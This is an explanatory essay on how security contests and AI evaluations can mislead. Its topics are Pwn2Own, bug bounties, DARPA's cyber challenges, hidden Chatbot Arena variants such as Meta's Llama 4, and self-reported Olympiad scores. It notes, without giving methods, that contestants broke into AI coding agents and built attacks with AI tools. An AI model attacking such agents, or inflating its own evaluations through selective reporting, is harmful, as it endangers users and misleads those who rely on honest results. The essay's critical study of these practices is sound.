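The set-up also excluded a plausible attack. Craver and colleagues suspected that the real system would reject a song if compression had damaged a fragile part of its watermark. A pirate could then try to repair that part instead of removing the whole watermark, but the checker could not accept such a solution.

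The team reported that the checker had accepted its attacks on all four watermarks. SDMI nevertheless announced that three of the six technologies had survived 447 submissions, according to BetaNews' *SDMI Says At Least Three Technologies Survived Hacker Test* (2000). SDMI had other reasonable criteria, including sound quality and whether an attack worked on other songs. But winners had to give up the right to discuss the findings to collect a prize. The team had refused, and understood that SDMI therefore no longer counted it as an entrant. It replied that the scientific question was whether pirates could defeat the technologies, regardless of who was eligible for a prize.

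### Open design and secrecy as an extra layer

While analysing one watermark, the same team worked out roughly how it hid its signal, then found a matching scheme in a public patent. This led them to discuss Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A user can replace a stolen key in minutes, but replacing a design may mean replacing every device that relies on it, and a single patent, leak or dismantled machine can make the design public.

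Under this principle, testers give attackers the whole design and withhold only the keys. The result then applies to opponents who have studied the system, which is the worst case that matters for an election.

Secrecy can still add protection to a sound design. Schneier observed that most academic cryptographers don't bother to reconstruct hidden ciphers, and that several, including the one on DVDs, were broken within months of becoming public, in some cases after years of wide use. A defender of secrecy could fairly say that it had protected those ciphers in the meantime. But Schneier also noted that military codebreakers have often reconstructed hidden systems. They have no reason to announce a success, so the owner may keep trusting a cipher that its most capable enemies can already read.

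Secrecy also keeps out people who would report flaws. In March 2019 Scytl's software was running a state election in New South Wales, Australia, where the code was not open to public review. The software contained at least one of the flaws researchers had found in the Swiss code. Secrecy did not protect the system from a weakness discovered elsewhere, just as it did not protect the closed Go program FineArt. Haines and colleagues argue that without a legal right to study such systems openly, the only people with an incentive to look for flaws are those who want to exploit them.

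An owner can get much of the benefit of both approaches by testing a system without the extra layers and keeping them when it is in use.

### Open code and repeated tests

Swiss Post and the canton of Geneva, which ran the country's only two online voting systems, withdrew them in mid-2019 (Federal Chancellery, 2020). In 2021, Swiss Post published all the core security components of a new system and began offering rewards, with no closing date, for finding flaws, according to its *Publications and source code*. The top reward is now 230,000 euros, more than four times the 2019 maximum. Four cantons received licences for trials in 2023, and the government has extended these to June 2027.

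Publishing so much also carries risks. Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025) reports that the company accidentally left an access token for an internal tool in a public file. Outsiders could not reach the tool, and Swiss Post found no evidence of misuse.

The company has also held a public intrusion test every year since 2022. About 3,400 people took part in the first, and none got in, according to Swiss Post (2022). The number of participants is still a poor measure of effort, however. Swiss Post's *The key facts about the 2024 e-voting hacker test* (2024) counts 6,923 internet addresses, but only 146 of them made more than 50 attacks on the voting server.

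In July 2026 Swiss Post switched off some of its outer network defences for twenty selected testers. Its spokesman, Stefan Dauner (2026), acknowledged in *Ensuring greater security* that these conditions differed from a real vote but said they allowed deeper testing. Dauner (2026), in *Hacker test passed*, says that the whole test produced 85 reports, and that Swiss Post confirmed six and paid about 38,000 francs for them. The most serious could have affected the voting server's availability, but not the security of votes already cast.

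Swiss Post says nobody has yet found a critical flaw in the new system. That is better evidence than the 2019 result, mainly because outsiders have been able to study the security components for five years. How much better depends on how many skilled people have read the difficult parts, such as the mixing proofs, and the yearly counts of internet addresses do not measure that.

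## Hacking competitions where contestants hide what they have found

The Swiss e-voting test gave participants four weeks to look for flaws. At Pwn2Own, a hacking competition now in its 19th year, contestants find the flaws at home and arrive with attacks already written. They keep these secret until they go on stage, so here the software's maker doesn't know which attacks to expect.

### The rules of Pwn2Own

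The organiser is the Zero Day Initiative, a programme owned by the security company Trend Micro. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker, or vendor, does not yet know about. The programme buys zero-days from researchers all year and passes them on to the vendors.

For the contest in Berlin in May 2026, the Zero Day Initiative required contestants to use flaws that nobody had published or reported to the vendor or the organiser. The targets ran the latest, fully patched software, normally with its default settings. The organisers drew the order of contestants at random, and each contestant had three attempts of up to ten minutes. Winners had to hand over the working attack and a paper explaining it. Trend Micro says that vendors know the target categories in advance but not the flaws, and have 90 days to issue a fix before the organiser publishes the details.

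If the vendor or the organisers already knew of a flaw, the organisers may still accept the entry for a smaller prize. A contestant who withdraws after the contest starts loses half the points the entry was worth.

A successful attack is direct evidence about worst-case performance, because it shows that someone who studied the current version could break into it. The time the attack takes on stage is much less informative.

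### Ten seconds on stage in 2009

In March 2009, at the Pwn2Own contest, the security researcher Charlie Miller broke into a fully patched MacBook through Apple's Safari browser. Keizer (2009) put the time at under ten seconds in *Researcher cracks Mac in 10 seconds at PWN2OWN, wins $5K*. A manager at TippingPoint, the contest's sponsor, told Softpedia only that the attack was over within two minutes. Miller confirmed to ITBusiness.ca that he had researched and written the attack before he arrived.

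Miller's claim that he had held the flaw since the previous year is plausible, but it rests on his word. After his win, he told the news site ZDNet that he had found it before the 2008 contest, where he could win only once, and had saved it. A message he posted two weeks before the 2009 contest, *Pwn2Own 2009 thoughts* (Miller, 2009), fits this account. He wrote that it was the time of year to "dig in my bag of 0-days for goodies to give out", but did not say which flaws he had or how old they were. The entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2009-1060 Detail*, does not confirm his account either, since it describes the flaw only as "unspecified".

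If the claim about the extra year is true, Miller had the flaw for about three million times as long as he needed to use it. Even if it is false, he had done the difficult work before the clock started. Stage times therefore can't show which product was hardest to break. The order in which products fell can't show this either. Softpedia wrote that Safari "fell first", but Miller, who broke it, had drawn the first slot.

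An attack's price is a somewhat better guide to its difficulty. According to OSNews, Miller thought another contestant's attack on Internet Explorer was worth at least $50,000, about ten times as much as his own. He could have sold his for more than the $5,000 prize, but he used it in the contest because he liked to show what he could do and his company liked the publicity.

### What a failed attempt shows

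The Berlin contest had 49 entries, going by the daily results that Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, published for the organiser.

| Outcome | Entries |
|---|---|
| Worked, with only new flaws | 26 |
| Worked, but partly a duplicate | 3 |
| Worked, but a duplicate | 7 |
| Did not work in the time allowed | 8 |
| Withdrawn | 5 |

The eight failed attempts, which Kovacs lists in the trade publication SecurityWeek, each targeted a different product. Other teams broke into five of those products at the same contest, including Microsoft SharePoint and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A sixth, an Oracle database, was hacked at the next contest, in Ireland in October. If the team that failed had been the only one to try, each of these products would have gone unbreached, and the result would have been a false negative.

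Only Safari and Firefox remain from the list of eight, and Firefox had a narrow escape.

### A patch just before the contest

A researcher known as ggwhyp had a working attack on Firefox but could not get a place in the Berlin contest, so he reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's maker. Mozilla released a fix the week of the contest. Dustin Childs, who speaks for the organiser, told Security Point Break that the fix "ended up knocking out other Firefox entries from the competition" (*Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own*, 2026).

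Two teams withdrew Firefox entries on the first day, and a third team's attempt failed on the second day. Childs gives no reasons, so these may or may not be the entries that the fix removed. Nobody broke into Firefox on stage. At least one person could have broken into it days earlier, but someone who saw only the results might think it had been hard to attack all spring.

This was a good outcome for Firefox users, since they got the fix before the contest and Mozilla knew of no attacks that had used the flaw. If one fix spoiled several entries, several people had probably found the same flaw, or built attacks that depended on it, and were keeping it secret at the same time.

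Withdrawals can be even harder to interpret. At the Irish contest in 2025, a team withdrew an attack on WhatsApp that could have earned a million dollars. SecurityWeek later reported that the team had disclosed only low-risk flaws to Meta, WhatsApp's owner. Yet Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026), which announced the next year's contest, says that the organisers "came close to seeing a functioning exploit". Without a demonstration, outsiders can't tell how close the team came to a working attack.

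### Duplicates and the flood of AI-found flaws

According to Trend Micro, most of the Berlin contestants used AI agents to develop their attacks, and only a few teams worked entirely without them. The organiser's year-round programme was receiving 450% more submissions than a year earlier. Nearly 100 contest entries arrived in the last 72 hours before registration closed, and for the first time the organisers turned away people with working attacks. Security Point Break repeats a count of more than 150 rejected researchers but did not check it.

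When many people search the same software with similar tools, we expect more of them to find the same flaws. Ten of the 36 attacks that worked in Berlin were at least partly duplicates. Nine of those ten were among the 23 successful attacks on AI products, and one was among the 13 on other targets. If duplicates were equally likely in both groups, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. All four working attacks on Anthropic's Claude products were duplicates. AI products are new and drew many entries, so contestants' use of AI may not be the main reason for the overlap.

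Windows 11 was the opposite case. Five teams broke its defences, and none of the five entries was a duplicate. This gives a rough idea of how many flaws there were to find. Suppose each team had picked one flaw at random from N that were equally easy to find. The chance that all five picks differed would be:

N(N − 1)(N − 2)(N − 3)(N − 4) / N⁵

This probability is 4% if N is 5, 30% if N is 10 and 81% if N is 50. So there were probably more than five such flaws, and perhaps far more, which means Microsoft could fix every one shown in Berlin and still have others left. If some flaws are easier to find than others, overlaps are more likely, so the lack of any suggests an even larger number of flaws.

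For Pwn2Own Ireland in October 2026, the organisers capped entries at 80 and accepted only people who had already earned $15,000 from the programme, plus up to ten newcomers. *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (Gibson, 2026) reports that contestants still demonstrated 98 new flaws and won $1,262,000. The year before, they had demonstrated 73 flaws and won $1,024,000. The targets and entry rules had changed since then, so the increase doesn't show that products had become less secure.

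At both Irish contests, some winning entries partly duplicated flaws that were already known. In 2025 a contestant won $17,500 for using four flaws against a smart-lighting hub, even though one matched an earlier entry (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025*). A year later a team earned $150,000 for breaking into Google's Pixel 10 phone, although its attack overlapped with a known problem (Antipov, 2026, *98 уязвимостей за три дня. Pwn2Own раздал участникам больше $1,26 млн*). The same article reports that nobody entered an attack against the iPhone 17, despite an offer of up to $300,000. Perhaps nobody had a working attack, or those who did knew a buyer who would pay more.

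### Whether contestants should wait

Miller made a good argument for the contest in his 2009 message, where he wrote that it was the only time of year when he looked for flaws without a paying client or a talk to prepare. Without a prize and an audience, some flaws would stay unfound, and finders would keep others secret or sell them to a private buyer. The contest also gives the vendor a working attack with a full explanation, which is hard to dismiss. Mozilla fixed a flaw from the previous year's contest within 21 hours, according to its *Firefox Security Response to pwn2own 2025* (2025).

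Secrecy also prevents vendors from preparing their software specially for the demonstration. If they learned of the flaws a month ahead, they would fix those and little else, and the audience would see the attacks fail.

Meanwhile, everyone who uses the software is at risk from the day someone finds the flaw until the day they install a fix. That includes the contestant's wait and then as much as 90 days more. The wait is harmless only if nobody else finds the flaw and misuses it. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that someone else finds it. The chance that this happens within a year is:

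1 − 0.97¹² ≈ 0.31

If the chance that someone else finds the same flaw is 10% a month, the chance over a year is 72%. The real rates are unknown, and duplicate entries at a contest can't be used to estimate them, because they reveal only what vendors, the organiser and other contestants already knew, and not what criminals had found. But AI has very probably raised the rate, and a wait of a year, such as Miller described, is harder to defend now than it was in 2009.

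Trend Micro, the organiser, has a commercial interest in this trade-off because it sells protection against the flaws it buys. It says its customers are protected an average of 115 days before everyone else. Within days of the Berlin contest, it released nine network filters, which help its customers while other users wait for the vendors' fixes.

The rules also reward waiting more than they need to. A contestant who reports a flaw to the vendor in January can't expect the full prize for it in May. The organisers could accept a dated report as proof of who was first, and pay for the flaw even if the vendor fixed it before the contest. For the most dangerous flaws, this seems worth losing some good demonstrations on stage, because users would get the fixes earlier.

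### The Cyber Grand Challenge: giving rivals the patched program

In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas, a contest that made it impossible to keep defences secret. Seven computer systems competed without human help. Each ran its own copies of the same set of programs, which were new to all of them. It had to find the flaws in the programs, repair its own copies and show that it could attack its rivals' copies.

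When a system replaced a program with a repaired version, the organisers gave that version to all the system's rivals. They could take it apart, see what had changed and look for anything the repair had missed. A repair that worked only because nobody had examined it was therefore unlikely to last. Pwn2Own contestants can study a vendor's software in the same way, but the rivals in Las Vegas could respond to each new version during the contest.

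For each program in each round, the score was a product of three numbers:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if the program stopped working properly, slowed down or used more memory. Security was 2 if no rival showed a successful attack on the program in that round, and 1 if any did. Evaluation started at 1 and rose towards 2 with the share of rivals that the system attacked successfully.

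Installing a repair took the program offline for a round, so its score for that round was zero. Suppose ten rounds remain and a rival has a chance p of succeeding against the unrepaired program in each. Leaving the evaluation factor aside, doing nothing earns an average of 10 × (2 − p). A perfect repair earns nothing in the first round and 2 in each of the other nine, or 18 in total. Repairing pays only if:

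18 > 10 × (2 − p), so p > 0.2

If the repair also reduces availability by 5%, p has to be above 0.29 for a net gain. With two rounds left, even a perfect repair isn't worthwhile. The scoring therefore discouraged slow repairs, frequent changes, and repairing flaws that rivals were unlikely to exploit.

These penalties are realistic up to a point, because companies also hesitate to take a working service offline. But a company that leaves a known flaw unpatched can lose far more than the contest's equivalent, half the points for a round. The winner, Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, was good at this contest. The contest's programs ran on a very simple operating system that DARPA had built for it, so the win was weak evidence about how Mayhem would handle a commercial browser.

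### The AI Cyber Challenge: flaws with a known answer

DARPA's next contest of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in copies of widely used open-source software without telling the seven finalists where. The finalists' AI systems had to find and repair the flaws without human help.

By DARPA's count, the systems together found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%, up from 37% at the semifinal a year earlier) and repaired 43 (61%, up from 25%). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied repairs for 11.

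The organisers had planted the flaws, so they knew that all seven systems had missed 16 of them, or 23%. Nobody can calculate such a figure for Pwn2Own, because nobody knows how many flaws remain in Windows or Firefox. The seven systems found the other 77% between them, so a user who runs only one should expect to find less. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The 18 real flaws that were found can't settle this, because nobody knows how many there were in total. The AI models available in late 2026 are also much stronger than those used to get these results.

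DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems as open-source software, and four of the seven were available on the day it announced the winners. Outsiders can therefore test whether the systems do as well on software the organisers didn't choose. Attackers can use them too, and that risk is one reason some AI companies have since restricted their best flaw-finding models to selected users. The finalists' systems also write repairs, but a repair protects people only once they install it, and attackers can exploit the flaw before then.

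## Chatbot Arena: private variants before a public ranking

Before a launch, a company can test many private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking of AI models. These versions appear under code names, and the company need not publish their results, so the public sees a rating only for the version the company chooses. Chatbot Arena leaves the other trials out of its public data, whereas Pwn2Own's organisers list a team's withdrawal.

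### How votes become ratings

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. It has since become a company, first named LMArena and now Arena. A visitor types a question and gets answers from two models, shown only as A and B. The visitor votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Hiding the names keeps a company's reputation from swaying the vote, much as anonymity made AlphaStar's rating more trustworthy. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

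The site chooses which models to pair. It then uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method, to find the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. The gap between two models' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other, using the same formula as Elo ratings in chess.

In late November 2026, 凤凰网 reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and that the tenth-ranked model had 1501. At those ratings, the leader would win about 54% of votes between the two, excluding ties. The models ranked seventh to tenth were within two points of each other.

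Each rating also has a standard error of about 347/√n points after n votes against equally strong opponents, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. A small chance error can therefore move a model several places in the ranking.

### Llama 4 in April 2025

In April 2025 Meta released two models that anyone could download, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, gave a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. That placed it above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers then discovered that the ranked version was not the one Meta had released.

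Two days after the release, LMArena wrote that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to please human voters. LMArena added that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel replied that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat and "also performs well on LMArena". The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* quotes both statements.

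LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer than its rivals', with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena ranked the downloadable version 32nd, below GPT-4o and other models that had mostly been available for some time (Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*).

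Meta had disclosed that the 1417 rating belonged to an experimental version, so the announcement was not false. But it encouraged readers to draw a conclusion about the released model that the rating did not support. Outsiders could notice the mismatch quickly because they could run the released model themselves.

### Counting the private variants

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that Meta had tested many other versions before the launch. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models in the ranking, and they acknowledged this interest.

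The team combined records of about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. These records omit private variants, so the team looked for them with a script that asked models who they were. The script collected 5,864 comparisons from January to March 2025, about 150 a day. The site discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the ratings.

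The script found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had 16 more in a separate ranking for models that interpret images. The researchers found none from academic labs.

A model's answer about its identity is imperfect evidence of who made it. Some of LMArena's own experimental systems gave replies identifying them as ChatGPT, and four of the 27 variants were attributed to Meta on the basis of only one or two replies. But another variant's replies named Meta 73 times, and the operators did not dispute the count in their long reply to the paper. The true number could be higher, since the script collected only a small sample of the site's traffic.

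Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34% of the sampled comparisons, while the startup Reka never got above 3.3%. Each figure is the company's maximum over all its models and days, which creates another selection effect, because a company with many models has more chances of an unusually high figure. But chance cannot explain a tenfold gap, since OpenAI's 34% came from 34 of 100 comparisons and has a standard error of about five percentage points.

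Each appearance also gives the developer a visitor's question to learn from. By the paper's estimate, Google had received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had received 29.7% combined. Private variants bring a developer more of this data. When Singh's team ran three variants instead of one, its share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

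### The best of 27

Suppose a company tests 27 variants that are all equally good, each with 3,000 votes. Their ratings will differ only by luck. The chance that the best of them falls less than z standard errors above the true level is:

P(best < z) = Φ(z)²⁷

Φ(z) is the chance that a single variant does so. Under this distribution, the best variant scores on average 2.0 standard errors above the true level, or 2.0 × 6.3 ≈ 13 points. In the November 2026 ranking, 13 points would have lifted a model from joint 18th place into the top ten.

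Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap could easily arise by chance. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

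Luck of this size cannot explain the gap between Llama 4's second and 32nd places. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a provider, evidently Meta, that tested 27 variants before one of them appeared in second place. In the two Cohere experiments, neighbouring models were about 3.5 points apart. If the spacing was similar higher up, second and 32nd place were about 100 points apart. That is far more than the best of 27 equal variants would gain by chance, so most of the difference must have come from the models themselves.

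### Luck and voters' taste

Variants of a model usually differ in quality, so picking the highest score also tends to pick a better model. Let σ_true be the standard deviation of the variants' true ratings and σ_noise the standard error from the limited number of votes. If both follow bell curves, the share of the winner's lead over the average variant that is real is:

σ_true² / (σ_true² + σ_noise²)

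Singh and colleagues use 20 points as an example of σ_true. With 3,000 votes per variant, the share is then 400 / (400 + 40), or 91%. The table shows the expected gain, in points, from choosing the best variant.

| Variants tested | Luck, if all are equally good | Real gain, if σ_true is 20 | Luck, if σ_true is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 29 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 38 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 43 | 4 |

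The more the variants differ in quality, the less luck matters, because the top-rated variant is usually the best one. Its rating may then be almost right for that variant but about 40 points above that of the company's typical variant. Nobody outside the companies knows how much their variants differ in quality.

A real gain in score means that visitors like the model's answers more, which can come from better reasoning or from longer answers and emoticons. To see how far a developer could tune a model to the site, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Chatbot Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from the site. Another AI model judged the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. The copy trained on no Arena examples won 23.5% of the time, and the copy trained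 on 70% Arena examples won 49.9%. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the 70% copy scored slightly lower than the copy with no Arena examples, at 65.9% against 66.5%.

The experiment shows that training on the site's questions can improve results on similar questions without improving general knowledge. It is weaker evidence about the ranking itself because it involved no human votes. ArenaHard results correlate closely with Arena ratings across ordinary models, but the correlation may not hold for a model trained to do well on one of them.

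LMArena argued that developers cannot prepare for the test because about 70% of each month's questions are new. Developers can still learn a good deal from the other 30% or so. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions their models received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

Tuning a model to people's taste is legitimate if its users share that taste. If Meta had released the experimental Maverick, its rating would have been a fair guide to how much voters liked the product. A company can also learn a lot by comparing its own variants on the Arena. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the versions' ratings implied. They think this is because voters judge near-copies on the few details that differ. A small lead over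 another version of the same model may therefore reflect a clearer preference than the same lead over a rival's model.

### When readers can correct for hidden trials

Economists study a similar problem, in which a seller runs private experiments and reveals only the favourable results. If buyers know which experiments the seller ran, they can treat an unreported result as a bad one. Sellers with fairly good results then publish them to avoid looking worse than they are, until only the worst results stay hidden. This process, known as unravelling, breaks down when a seller who reports nothing may have had nothing to report. A company that publishes one rating may have tested one variant or 27, and readers who don't know the number can't tell how much to subtract from the rating to correct for selection.

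A published count of attempts would help, but readers also need to know how similar the attempts were. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many hidden variants it would take to make a published lead statistically unconvincing. On a benchmark with fixed questions, similar variants tend to get the same questions right, so each extra one adds less to the chance of a lucky high score than an independent one would. In their examples, 27 related variants required the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

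This discount applies less to Chatbot Arena. Two identical copies of a model would get the same score on a fixed test if they gave the same answers, but on the Arena different voters judge them on different questions, as happened with Cohere's two copies.

Yang and Chen also examined 394 cases where one model led the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed questions. Even with no hidden trials, 391 of the leads were too small to be statistically convincing. Ordinary uncertainty is therefore enough to put most of these leads in doubt, and hidden trials matter mainly for the few that would otherwise look solid.

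The simplest correction is to test the chosen variant again and count only the new votes. Its earlier good luck then has no effect on the new rating, and nobody needs to know how many variants lost. If the old votes stay in the calculation, the luck fades more slowly. After 3,000 votes before release and 2,000 after it, the 13 points from the best of 27 equal variants would shrink to about:

13 × 3,000 / 5,000 ≈ 8

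By 27,000 votes in total, it would be between one and two points.

### The operators' reply

Arena answered the paper point by point. Its strongest objection was to a simulation in which private testing raised a model's rating by 100 points or more. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note, argues that this number came from an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. The operators ran their own simulation with real Arena data and identical variants, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 points in the table. Singh and colleagues have since revised their main estimate to about 50 points for 20 differing variants, although a summary in the same paper still gives 100 points for ten variants.

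In their note, the operators also say the paper confuses luck with real differences between variants. The effect of luck shrinks as new votes arrive, and the operators consider helping a developer find its best model "part of a benchmark's job". They are right that luck alone is a small effect. But Willison, responding to an earlier statement from the operators, pointed out that the unpublished scores would also help people judge how well companies are doing at building useful models. A company that reaches a score of 1417 once in 27 attempts is less likely to do as well with its next release than one that reaches it on the first try, and the ranking does not distinguish them.

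Several of the other disputes are about definitions or missing detail:

- Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models' share and gave 40.9%. The lower figure left out open-weight models such as Llama. The revised paper's figures for both kinds add up to 38.6%, so little disagreement remains.
- Arena said that the scores of the two identical Cohere models were within the expected error and that the paper had left out the margins. The paper now includes them.
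- Arena rejected the claim that training on its data could improve results by 112%, since that figure came from ArenaHard and an AI judge. It is the relative rise from 23.5% to 49.9%, so it does not predict a gain in Arena rating.

The two sides disagree more seriously about fairness. Arena said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues counted six from Cohere and said the company had entered private variants only for their study, after learning of the practice in conversations with Arena's operators. Both accounts may be true, since a published policy can still be little known. Having no fixed limit also helps a company with many unfinished models more than a university with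 one.

Arena did not deny showing some models more often. It said it favours the best ones to give visitors a better experience, and LMArena adds that it favours new ones so that their ratings settle quickly. These are sensible aims for a website, but showing these models more often also gives the largest companies more data.

The operators make a good case for private testing itself. Developers can find out which tone or coding style people prefer before choosing what to release, and visitors can try new models early. By its second anniversary, the site had run more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models, according to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*. The operators publish scores only for models that people can use, so that others can check the scores. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has valid uses, but want the site to publish every variant's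 score permanently and limit each provider to perhaps three variants at a time. The site could move towards this by publishing only the number of variants and the spread of their scores, which would reveal little about unreleased products.

### The rules since 2025

After the Llama 4 episode, LMArena said it would update its policies to support "fair, reproducible evaluations". In its reply to Singh and colleagues, it also promised to mark retired models clearly and to state that every provider may test several variants. It planned to label a model's score "provisional" until the model received 2,000 votes after release, but only if the provider had tested more than ten variants at once.

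The rule Arena announced on 18 September 2025 seems broader. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, any model that was first tested anonymously and then released gets a "preliminary" tag until it has enough new votes. The entry gives neither a minimum number of variants nor the number of votes required. The tag was still in use a year later, when 凤凰网 reported that a new Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had entered the ranking in eighth place with a preliminary score.

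Readers can learn from the tag that luck may have affected a score, but not how many variants the company tried. Arena also has a commercial reason to be careful about publishing failures. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that it began selling detailed evaluations to AI companies and other businesses in September 2025, and that by June 2026 these sales were bringing in $100 million a year on an annualized basis. Some of these customers are the companies whose unsuccessful variants would become public, though this is not evidence that Arena favours them.

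In July 2026, Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in four of its specialised rankings, using only votes from 1 July onwards. It gave no reason in its changelog. Arena could do the same for every model with private variants by counting only votes cast after release. This would remove the part of the score due to luck without revealing anything about the variants that lost, but it would not remove the advantage from tuning to voters' taste.

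## Mathematics results from unreleased models

Secrecy about an AI system matters much less when judging a proof than when judging a leaderboard rating. A mathematician can check a proof without using the model, and a correct proof is still correct if the model failed a hundred times before writing it. A high rating on Chatbot Arena, however, means less if a company tried 27 variants to get it. Even with a proof, outsiders still depend on the developer to tell them how often the system succeeds, what it costs to run and how much people helped it.

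### Two gold-medal scores in July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students. It has six problems worth seven points each, and in 2025 a gold medal required 35 of the 42 points. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported a score of 35 from a model the public could not use. Both models solved every problem except the sixth.

OpenAI announced its result first, on 19 July. In the announcement, which Willison quotes, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei wrote that the model had worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Three former Olympiad medallists, recruited by OpenAI, marked each proof independently and then agreed on a score. DeepMind announced its result two days later, after the Olympiad's graders had marked its proofs by the same standard as the students'. OpenAI's choice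 of graders matters less because the company published the proofs, so anyone could mark them again.

The two companies described the organisers' wishes differently. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said the Olympiad's board had asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their applause. Noam Brown of OpenAI said an organiser had asked his team only to wait until after the closing ceremony, and that the team had done so.

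Neither company disclosed how much computing its model had used or how many candidate proofs it had produced for each problem. Both said their models followed several lines of reasoning at once. Brown told Reuters OpenAI's run had been very expensive but gave no figure. DeepMind disclosed that it had trained its model on a collection of good solutions and included general hints about Olympiad problems in the instructions. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, confirmed DeepMind's score but said the organisers could not check how much computing AI companies had used or whether people had helped.

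Wei also said that OpenAI's method was general and not built for the contest. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a blog post from that month, calls this the most impressive thing about the result. The claim was also one of the hardest to check, since the proofs would look the same however OpenAI had trained the model.

Later in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which reached a gold-medal score on the same problems. As Willison notes, anyone can download the model, so outsiders can measure how often it succeeds and at what cost. But by then the problems and their solutions had been public for months.

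### Tao's warning about formats

On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao warned on Mastodon that an AI system's apparent ability can vary enormously with the test conditions and the way the system's makers report the results. He imagined an Olympiad team whose leader bends the rules. The leader might give the students days instead of hours, rewrite the questions in an easier form, or steer the students away from dead ends. All six students might work on one problem together, or each might write a solution and let the leader submit only the best. If no solution was good enough, the team could withdraw without anyone knowing it had taken part.

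The students would still have written every solution. But Tao thought that a team that might not reliably win bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of these altered rules.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a student has a 50% chance of solving each problem. The chance of solving at least five out of six is:

(6 + 1) / 2⁶ ≈ 11%

Now let six such students work separately on every problem, with a leader who can recognise a correct solution. The team solves each problem unless all six students fail, so its chance on each is 1 − 0.5⁶, or 98.4%. Its chance of solving at least five is:

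0.984⁶ + 6 × 0.984⁵ × 0.016 ≈ 99.6%

Real attempts are not fully independent, and recognising a correct proof is difficult, so the true gain would be smaller. Still, two systems with the same medal could differ greatly in how well they do on a single attempt.

Tao said he would not comment on any company's self-reported result unless the company had disclosed its method before the competition. Advance disclosure stops a company from choosing the most flattering format after seeing the results, and it lets others notice if the company quietly withdraws. He added that his remarks were not about any single result. His remarks are a good reason not to treat the two scores as measurements of the same thing or compare them directly with a student's, though they don't cast doubt on the proofs of July 2025.

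### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal model that OpenAI was still working to release. A month earlier, the same model had produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

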